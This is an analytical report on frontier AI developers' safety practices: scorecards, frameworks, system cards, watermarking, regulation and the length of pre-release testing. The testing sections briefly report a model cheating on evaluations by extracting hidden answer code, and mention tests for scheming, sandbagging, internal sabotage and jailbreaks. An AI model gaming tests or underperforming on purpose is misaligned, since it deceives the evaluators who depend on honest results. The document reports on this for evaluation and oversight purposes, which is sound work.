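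Scores can also be too high, because nobody checked the statements that earned points. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations. Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's own platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation, but they chose to reward a constructive step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere.

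The researchers accept that complete openness about security could help thieves. But at least one company met each of the weight-security items, so they argue that other companies could disclose as much without helping thieves. They also note that companies made these promises in public and often speak in favour of transparency.

This is good advice to companies, but it is little help in judging what they do. If a general statement takes almost no effort and earns a little goodwill, a company with good security should be willing to make one, so silence is some evidence that the security is poor. That evidence is weak because outsiders can't verify the statement, which limits the goodwill it earns, and a company may not think it worth having lawyers approve the wording.

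Asking companies directly has the same problem. Wang and colleagues recount that the journalist Melissa Heikkilä contacted the first seven signatories in 2024, and six replied. Heikkilä found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reports. These findings largely match the later study's, but both relied on what companies chose to tell outsiders, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

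### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies, including xAI, and uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports and tests by other organisations. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F.

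The table gives the grades of the five developers most relevant here. The last column shows the average grade on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D | 2.2 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D | 1.9 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− | 1.8 |
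| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F | 1.6 |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F | 1.5 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | 0.7 |

Information sharing is the highest-scoring area and existential safety the lowest, and all nine companies scored better on information sharing than on existential safety. A company can earn marks for information sharing by publishing the instructions it gives its models, signing international codes or answering the institute's own survey. Most of these steps cost little, and outsiders can easily see whether a company has taken them. Existential safety is about preparing for models that match or exceed human abilities. It covers a company's strategy for controlling such models, its monitoring of models used internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. This work costs far more, and outsiders can see only some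 of it.

The contrast fits the claim, but the difficulty of the problem explains it at least as well. The reviewers graded against an absolute standard, and nobody yet has a proven method for controlling a model much more capable than people, so a company could spend heavily on this problem and still get a D+. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also scored above the rest largely because of their published research and their support for outside researchers, which are both expensive and visible.

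The change in grades over time doesn't support the claim either. In the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic had an A− for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B, xAI a C+ and Meta a D. A year later, all of these grades except Meta's had fallen. On existential safety, OpenAI rose from an F to a D+, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind each rose by one step. The gap between the two sets of grades narrowed from about 2.3 grade points to 1.5 for these five developers, but it should have widened if companies were steadily putting more effort into whatever outsiders can see. The institute added indicators and a new reviewer between editions, so small changes may not mean much.

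The grader's policy views can also affect the grades. The Future of Life Institute, which awards them, is a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology and campaigns publicly on AI alongside its research. Its president, MIT professor Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found the lack of plans for managing superintelligence "kind of jarring". One indicator under information sharing is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company can lose marks for disagreeing with that policy, however much information it shares.

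The institute selected the seven reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They include Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, whose organisation Encode campaigns for the regulation of AI. Reviewers graded only the areas they knew. The institute set no weights for the indicators within an area, so one reviewer could base a grade mostly on a company's research and another mostly on its strategy. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the reviewers agreed, although they can for the White House study.

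With so few reviewers, one person can noticeably change a grade. If three people grade an area and one of them changes a B to a C, the average falls by a third of a letter, about the difference between a B and a B−. The difference between Z.ai's overall score of 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 is therefore too small to be meaningful. But Anthropic's B+ for information sharing and D+ for existential safety are two whole letters apart, a gap too large for one strict reviewer to explain.

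The Index has no separate indicator for weight security, one of the most important examples behind the claim. The Future of Life Institute says that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it, and it chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences. In the White House study, Wang and colleagues instead gave companies a zero when they found no evidence. The Index's approach is fairer to the companies, but a company that neglected its security would lose few marks for it.

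The survey partly makes up for this. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, which sets out how staff can report wrongdoing. But the evidence for Google DeepMind and Meta included related material, such as an anonymous hotline, and policy details shared through the survey. A scorer who looked only for a published policy would have given both companies a zero.

OpenAI disclosed in the survey that its staff had been using a model widely inside the company for some time before outside testers finished their work. No other company explained how outside testing related to internal use. The reviewers could criticise OpenAI's timing only because OpenAI had revealed it, which gives other companies a reason to say less.

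### SaferAI's ratings of written promises

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, avoids the disclosure problem by rating only safety frameworks. These are public, so raters can see whether a promise is missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

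These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that other industries built up over decades. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion, and got 51%, almost three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Other industries have long had dedicated risk executives and internal audits, but only Anthropic described anything like such an executive, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

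Visibility alone, then, doesn't make companies write strong frameworks, even though strong wording costs no more to publish than vague wording. Companies may leave promises out because keeping them would cost money.

SaferAI's ratings can't show what companies do in practice. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Meta overtook Google DeepMind in July 2025, after scoring half as much the previous October. A company can rise that quickly by rewriting a document. Google DeepMind responded that the ratings left out some of its safety work, which they do by design. The ratings also aren't a fully independent check on the AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, although its reviewers decided the grades themselves.

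## Publishing frameworks, system cards and other safety documents

Safety documents are cheap to produce, and anyone can see whether a company has published one, so the record is easier to check than the record on security. If the claim that developers favor cheap, visible measures holds anywhere, frontier developers should have published safety frameworks and system cards early and kept publishing them.

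### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Three of the five leading developers had therefore published frameworks before promising at the summit to do so. Meta and xAI waited until February 2025, the deadline for keeping that promise.

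The deadline for publishing frameworks was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. METR's list of published frameworks, dated 8 February, names eight companies, five of which (Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) published theirs that month. Publicly promising to publish by a set date seems to have worked, though only at the last moment.

xAI met the deadline in form only. It published a draft that applied to future models and promised a final version within three months. The final version came out on 20 August 2025, more than three months after that second deadline.

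METR counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, while 20 companies had signed at Seoul or later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* accounts for the other eight. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Of the eight, only 01.AI and MiniMax have much of an excuse, since they signed in the month of the deadline.

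All five leading developers published a framework, compared with seven of the other 15 signatories (47%). This gap is fairly consistent with the claim that visibility affects adoption, because a framework costs about the same for every developer to produce, but far more people look for OpenAI's than for Inflection's.

The signatories had promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks. Those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have none. On a strict reading, fewer than half of the 20 companies published what they had promised.

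METR's breakdown also allows a small test of whether companies leave out expensive promises. All twelve frameworks describe how the company will update the document and some form of oversight. Nine set conditions for halting a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities. Among the five leading developers, only xAI's framework lacks the last two. More expensive promises are generally less common, but security for model weights is an exception. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include it, although it is among the most expensive measures, with the cost coming later.

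There is no newer full count, but at least two of the signatories without frameworks, Mistral and Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which never signed, had none either. The companies that already had frameworks were revising them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, five of them from 2026.

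### System cards that came late or not at all

System cards have a worse record than frameworks among the leading developers. In 2025 three of them released an important model without one.

| Model | Released | System card | Delay | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | – | It was not a frontier model |
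| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | None given publicly |

Google's explanation is hard to accept. It called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, but it also described the model as its most capable and opened it to people with free accounts within days. A model that millions of people can use has been released, even if it is labelled experimental. Google did say that it had tested the model for safety before the release, and if so, its lapse was in disclosure rather than testing.

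OpenAI has the better argument about whether GPT-4.1 needed its own system card, because the White House commitments cover only significant new models and OpenAI already had more capable ones on sale. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wouldn't get a card because it didn't push the frontier. But OpenAI decided for itself which models counted as significant, and GPT-4.1 was better at programming than the model it replaced. A month later, OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page.

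The clearest failure is xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report, which safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but nobody outside xAI could see the results for six weeks.

People noticed all three omissions almost at once, and two of the three developers then produced a card. Visibility therefore seems to have prompted corrections, but none of the companies held back its model until the card was ready.

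By 2026 critics mostly complained about what the reports contained. The Future of Life Institute made recommendations to the five leading developers in July 2026, and none was to start publishing system cards. Google had published one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Meta has promised what it calls preparedness reports in its new framework. The Institute praised Anthropic, which now also publishes periodic Risk Reports, for testing whether models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. It credited OpenAI with the broadest range of tests, and told xAI that its testing had "gaping holes", with no data on AI research.

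David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and helped draft the company's safety framework, resigned after three and a half years there. Robinson explained the decision in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, according to a Reuters account in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. In Robinson's view, the company relied too much on releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards once problems appeared, and should work more like the nuclear and aviation industries.

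OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. That doesn't really answer the criticism, which is about the everyday pace of launches. Robinson is only one person, and left unhappy, but saw the work behind a dozen reports that the public could only read. If Robinson is right, OpenAI kept up the visible measure of publishing reports but took too little care over the work behind them, which is the subtler form of the claim.

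### Documents that nobody demanded

Critics ask for frameworks and system cards by name. Other safety documents cost just as little to publish, and the leading developers treat them very differently. The table shows the situation on 3 June 2026, based on the Future of Life Institute's evidence.

| Document or public step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
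| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report to the G7's voluntary scheme | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Full whistleblowing policy | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Detailed description of how its models should behave | Yes | Yes | No | Promised | No |

The G7 scheme is a questionnaire on safety and governance, and the answers appear on a public website. Filling it in takes a few weeks' work at most. The document in the last row, a description of how a company's models should behave, also takes little work if the company has already decided this. OpenAI's description, the Model Spec, is about 28,000 words long. Anthropic published a new version of its own, called a constitution, in January 2026.

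Low cost and high visibility are evidently not enough to ensure that developers adopt a measure. All five developers published the document they had promised by a set date, but only two published the two documents that few people outside the field had asked for. Those two companies published everything on the list, which suggests that a company's general attitude to openness matters at least as much as the features of each measure.

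Whistleblowing policies also show that publication is a poor guide to quality. The Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using published documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Google's unpublished policy scored about as well as the two published ones.

The published policies also have odd gaps. Anthropic scored 10 and OpenAI scored 0 for letting staff report anonymously and still exchange messages with the investigator. The scores were reversed for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Meta's published policy is reasonable, but the reviewers thought the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that bars a former employee from criticising Meta.

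OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, five months after the news site Vox revealed that departing staff had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing their shares. Although publishing the policy cost little, OpenAI did so only in response to the scandal.

### Whether disclosure is rising or falling

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including the training data, the computing power and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the latest average as 41.

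Some of that fall reflects changes in the questions and in which companies were scored. The researchers added questions on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and made several old ones stricter. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and adding a few companies that disclose little can lower the average even if no other company's score changes.

The addition of new companies to the index can't explain why individual companies' scores fell. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Stricter questions must account for part of this, but they applied to every company, and drops this large suggest that Meta and Mistral also disclosed less. Technical disclosure has probably declined since 2024, but the size of the decline is uncertain.

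The decline is some evidence against the claim, because describing a model's training data takes little staff time. But the description can help a rival, or the lawyers of an author whose books are in the data. The Index found that training data is one of the subjects on which companies are most opaque.

IBM got the highest score, although it signed the Seoul commitments and then published no framework for severe risks. Companies seem to publish what their own customers and critics read, and IBM sells mainly to large businesses, which want to know where a model's data came from and have less reason to ask whether it could help somebody build a weapon.

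### Marking images but not text

Content marking comes close to a controlled comparison, because the same companies, facing the same critics, had to decide whether to make AI-generated images and AI-generated text recognisable. Companies quickly adopted marking for images and sound, the White House commitment on which they scored highest, but hardly adopted it for text.

A hidden mark in text works through the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word, or piece of a word, from a list of likely candidates. A secret key can make some candidates slightly more likely to be picked. A reader sees nothing unusual, but someone with the key can count the favoured words in a long enough passage and work out that the pattern is very unlikely to be chance.

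OpenAI built a tool to mark ChatGPT's text so that it could be detected, but didn't release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and that, by OpenAI's figures, it detected 99.9% of texts that contained enough writing from ChatGPT. In one OpenAI survey, people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one. In another, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI marked its text and a rival didn't.

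OpenAI publicly gave other reasons, according to the Future of Life Institute. People can defeat the watermark by altering the whole text, for example by having another model reword it, and a detector might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT because English isn't their first language. Both points are fair, but OpenAI labels its images even though anyone can strip those labels too. The difference is probably that watermarking text would lose users, since many people who ask ChatGPT for an essay don't want anyone to find out, while few mind a label on a picture.

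The public wanted the measure and would have seen it, but customers didn't want it. In the adoption model, v is about the same for text as for images, but d is far larger for text. This is some of the best evidence in the record that cost can prevent developers from adopting a measure even when it is visible.

Google, by contrast, uses its SynthID system to mark both images and text from Gemini. In a trial on nearly 20 million answers, users didn't rate the marked text any lower. Google may also have avoided losing most of the users who would leave to escape detection, because its detector is open only to journalists, media professionals and researchers it has approved from a waiting list. A teacher can't use it to check an essay, so a student has little reason to switch to another chatbot.

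By June 2026 OpenAI still wasn't marking text, and the Institute found no text marks from Anthropic, Meta or xAI. In China, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba label their text because a national standard has required it since 2025 and the government enforces it. The condition in OpenAI's survey, that a rival didn't mark its text, no longer applies once a rule covers every competitor. The Chinese measure differs somewhat, however, because the standard requires visible labels and information attached to the file, both of which are easy to delete, while marks embedded in the content are optional. The EU's AI Act also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, a duty originally scheduled for August 2026.

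### Publication becomes a duty

Since 2025 three sets of rules have changed the calculation for the other documents. The maximum fines differ enormously.

| Rules | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
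| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 succeeded a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls SB 53 much narrower than the vetoed bill and "very light-touch". Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that the duty to publish a report on each new model applies to more developers than the duty to publish a framework, because it covers anyone who trains a model above the law's threshold for computing power, whatever their revenue.

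The report is due before the developer releases the model, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, so a delay like Grok 4's would now break the law. Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) adds that large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and that only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty.

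Tech.co's *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies* reports that the fine under SB 53 is up to $1 million. That is 0.2% of $500 million, the yearly revenue above which a company must publish a framework. A company with yearly revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $300 million in the EU. If SB 53 changes what companies do, it is probably because an official finding that a developer broke a safety law would be embarrassing.

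The EU's rules carry heavier penalties but require companies to publish less. A company can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the Code of Practice, a set of detailed guidelines. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only where needed to deal with the risks. By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused.

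The documents have improved somewhat since then. The Future of Life Institute found that all five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic and OpenAI both updated their whistleblowing policies in the first months of 2026, just after SB 53 began to require an anonymous channel for internal reports. Meta was writing a new procedure for staff to report catastrophic risks.

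Other changes are harder to find. Five months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI told the Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It can meet the 15-day deadline without one, but a written procedure is among the cheapest safety measures. Anthropic had published its own procedure, which names the role that takes charge and the steps that follow.

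A legal duty may also make the documents vaguer. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so the state can now fine it for breaking any precise promise it makes there. In February 2026 a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its framework by releasing a programming model without safeguards that the framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Vagueness was already common before the law. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found commitments so vague that readers often couldn't predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had complied.

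### Why cheap documents go missing

Haste best explains the late system cards, though it can't explain a document that stays missing for years. Google and xAI both said, or let an adviser say, that the tests were done, and both published within six weeks. Writing up results takes time from the people who are busiest in the days before a launch, and a rival's next model may be a week away. On this account, a system card costs little money but can still hold up a launch if the company really waits for it. Robinson's description of the pace at OpenAI also supports this explanation.

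Developers are probably less willing to publish unflattering results. The better evidence for this is what published cards omit. Amazon, Google and Meta, for example, ran attacks on their own models and left out the results. The lapses of 2025 are poor evidence, because a company that wanted to bury bad results would be unlikely to publish them a few weeks later.

Publishing safety documents carries a growing legal risk. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI, and their complaint cites its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, as evidence that the company deliberately removed protections. A developer that had never written such a document would have given the family's lawyers less evidence. Google, Meta and xAI had not published one by June 2026. Fear of lawsuits may be the reason, but that is a guess, since none of them has said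 so and Meta has promised to publish one.

The lack of an interested audience explains more of the pattern than the other three explanations. It fits the gap between the five leading developers and the rest of the Seoul signatories, IBM's high transparency score, and the neglect of whistleblowing policies until a scandal made them news. It also suggests a correction to the usual claim about visibility, since being easy to see doesn't make a developer more likely to publish a document that nobody looks for. Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not done so by June 2026. It did sign the EU's Code, which obliges it to write one for a regulator that can fine it.

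## Time for safety testing before release

A system card can list the same tests whether the testers had three days or three months. More time lets them test more thoroughly, and the main disadvantage for the developer is a later release.

### What more time buys

A model may fail a test only because it had poor instructions or the wrong tools. To draw out its full abilities, testers rewrite the instructions, add software tools, allow more attempts, or train the model further on specialised material such as biology (fine-tuning). They also have to read through the results, which takes longer as models get better at finding shortcuts.

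A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it discarded them (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considered none of these figures robust, and relied partly on scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. With more time, METR could have repaired the tasks or written harder ones.

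With more time, testers can also examine the version that customers will get. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so early testers work on a checkpoint, a saved intermediate version. Testing a checkpoint need not delay the release, but a full round of tests on the final version usually does. OpenAI gave outside testers both early checkpoints and final candidates of its o3 model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

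Outside testers have to design their own experiments if they want to do more than repeat the developer's tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

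### What a week of delay costs

The cost of delay depends mostly on competitors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would earn an extra $50 million a week until a competitor overtakes it in 12 weeks. Each week of testing would shorten that period by a week, so four more weeks would cost $200 million, a third of the extra earnings. If no competitor were coming, the developer would earn the same money four weeks later.

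Developers don't publish figures on what delay costs them, but their lobbying gives some idea. A May 2026 draft of a US order on early government access to new models allowed the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials pushed for 14, and the signed version allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The companies may also have worried about secrecy, but the dispute over the number of days suggests that delay was a large part of their concern.

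### Testing periods by model

The table shows how long testers had before a release. Most entries come from system cards and METR's reports, as collected in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did the research for that piece, and miclchen spot-checked it. The figures for OpenAI's own staff come from press accounts of a Financial Times report.

| Model | Released | Testers | Time reported |
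|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI staff and outside groups | About six months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About ten weeks |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
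| o3 | April 2025 | OpenAI staff and outside groups | "Just days" for some |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute; US institute (CAISI) | 8 days; one week |
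| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute; US institute | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio (biology) | 8 days |

Testing time fell most between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-preview that September. METR's time with OpenAI's models then rose from six days to three weeks over the following year, before falling to two weeks. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models was never much more than a week. Testing periods have stayed far below GPT-4's, though they have not shrunk steadily.

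These periods are also short by the standard of the EU's Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most tests of serious risks. Of the ten models in the table released since September 2024, only GPT-5 came close to that. METR had access to it four weeks before release, though the evaluation took three weeks.

The comparison has weaknesses. Many companies disclose no testing period, and those that do may not be typical. A tester with seven days of access may have done only four days' work. GPT-4's six months also include testing by OpenAI's own staff, while most later entries cover testing by a single outside group.

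### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The only detailed account of OpenAI's internal testing is an April 2025 report in the Financial Times. Citing eight people familiar with the matter, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to assess its latest models. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), adds that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. One current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

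The sources also had two technical complaints, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former technical employee thought it was bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the model OpenAI would release. The other complaint was that OpenAI had promised to check for dangerous abilities with specially fine-tuned models, but had done so only with older, weaker ones. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for o3-mini.

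OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated safety framework.

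The claim that testers had "just days" isn't true of all of them, since METR had at least 15 days with o3. But METR had only six days with o1-preview, seven months before the story appeared, so the main complaint is credible. OpenAI's reply on checkpoints may well be true, although outsiders can't check it. Its reply on fine-tuning is weaker, because testing an old model can't rule out a danger in a more capable one.

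OpenAI did run this kind of test later in 2025, for a model called gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and outside reviewers spent several weeks checking the method. Some of their advice changed the tests, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI was about to release the weights of gpt-oss, after which anyone could fine-tune the model in the same way and OpenAI could not withdraw it. OpenAI was evidently willing to spend weeks on a test when it would be unable to undo a mistake.

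### Faster tests and smaller updates

Automation plausibly explains part of the decline. Before a limited preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request. About 4,200 chips could do that in a week. At an assumed $2 an hour, the search cost $1.4 million, which is little compared with the cost of even a few days' delay. A developer in a hurry will therefore buy more computing power before it accepts a later release date.

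Automation helps outside testers too. METR used an AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). The system caught many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But automation doesn't help much with designing a new kind of experiment, which Apollo needed time to do.

Many releases are small updates, for which most of the earlier evidence still holds. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5 for the dangers it examined, so two weeks of testing may have been enough. That reasoning would not apply to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Small updates also add up, and if developers only briefly check each one against the last, they may never thoroughly test the total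 change.

One solution is to stop tying the most thorough tests to release dates. METR has moved towards periodic assessments of whole companies. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists exercises in early 2026 and from August to October, and METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all taken part in pilot assessments. However, a longer testing period is of little use if the few qualified testers are busy. METR didn't test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity and partly because it was already working on a longer assessment with OpenAI.

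Periodic assessments also cover models that a developer uses internally before release. This matters because a model can do harm inside the company, for example by sabotaging research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that models like Astra must pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they behave as intended, before staff can use them. The requirement can slow OpenAI's own research and outsiders can't observe it, so it is a small counterexample to the claim that developers put off safety measures like this.

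### Why long human trials arrive too late

The most convincing way to find out whether a model helps people make a biological weapon is to run a trial with novices. Typically, one group attempts harmless laboratory work with the model's help and another with only the internet. The difference in their success rates measures the model's effect. Written questions can't measure this, because someone may know the right answer and still ruin the experiment.

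Such trials take months to recruit for and run. In its explanation of the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It therefore can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing quick tests doesn't prove the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The explanation doesn't include the trial's design or any figures, so readers can't judge how much of the ambiguity came from the delay rather than the results themselves.

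Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a four-month trial that began the day Opus 4.5 was released would have ended with a newer model already on sale.

Late trials can still reveal a danger in a new model, but they can't show that it is safe. If novices got real help from the old model, they would probably get at least as much from the new one, so the finding would still justify stronger safeguards. A finding that they got no help from the old model is weak evidence about the new one.

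Waiting for a trial also makes sense only if the result could change the release decision. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards. For a developer that does this, months of extra testing would mostly show whether the safeguards had been necessary. That is a reasonable argument against waiting if the safeguards work.

OpenAI has used a quicker substitute for running a laboratory course for beginners. It invited biology experts to try their own scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that answer any request, and to rate how much the model would help a novice. These ratings are expert predictions rather than measurements of how novices perform with the model.

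### What outside testers can see and publish

Outside testing was irregular at first. In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, METR seemed to have no special access after that. The next joint evaluation on METR's list dates from August 2024.

Testers have since gained deeper access. They often get a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. METR had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and could read its unedited reasoning. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also showed the UK institute the design of its monitoring system and the monitoring models' reasoning, according to the Future of Life Institute. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI and Meta reported giving testers helpful-only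 models, and Google DeepMind reported removing the filters relevant to each test. None of the three reported letting outsiders fine-tune a model or inspect its weights.

Testers accept restrictions in return for access. OpenAI's testers sign confidentiality agreements, and their contracts treat anything they learn from an unreleased model as confidential. They must submit their findings for approval before publishing them. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers regardless of their findings, but METR doesn't accept payment.

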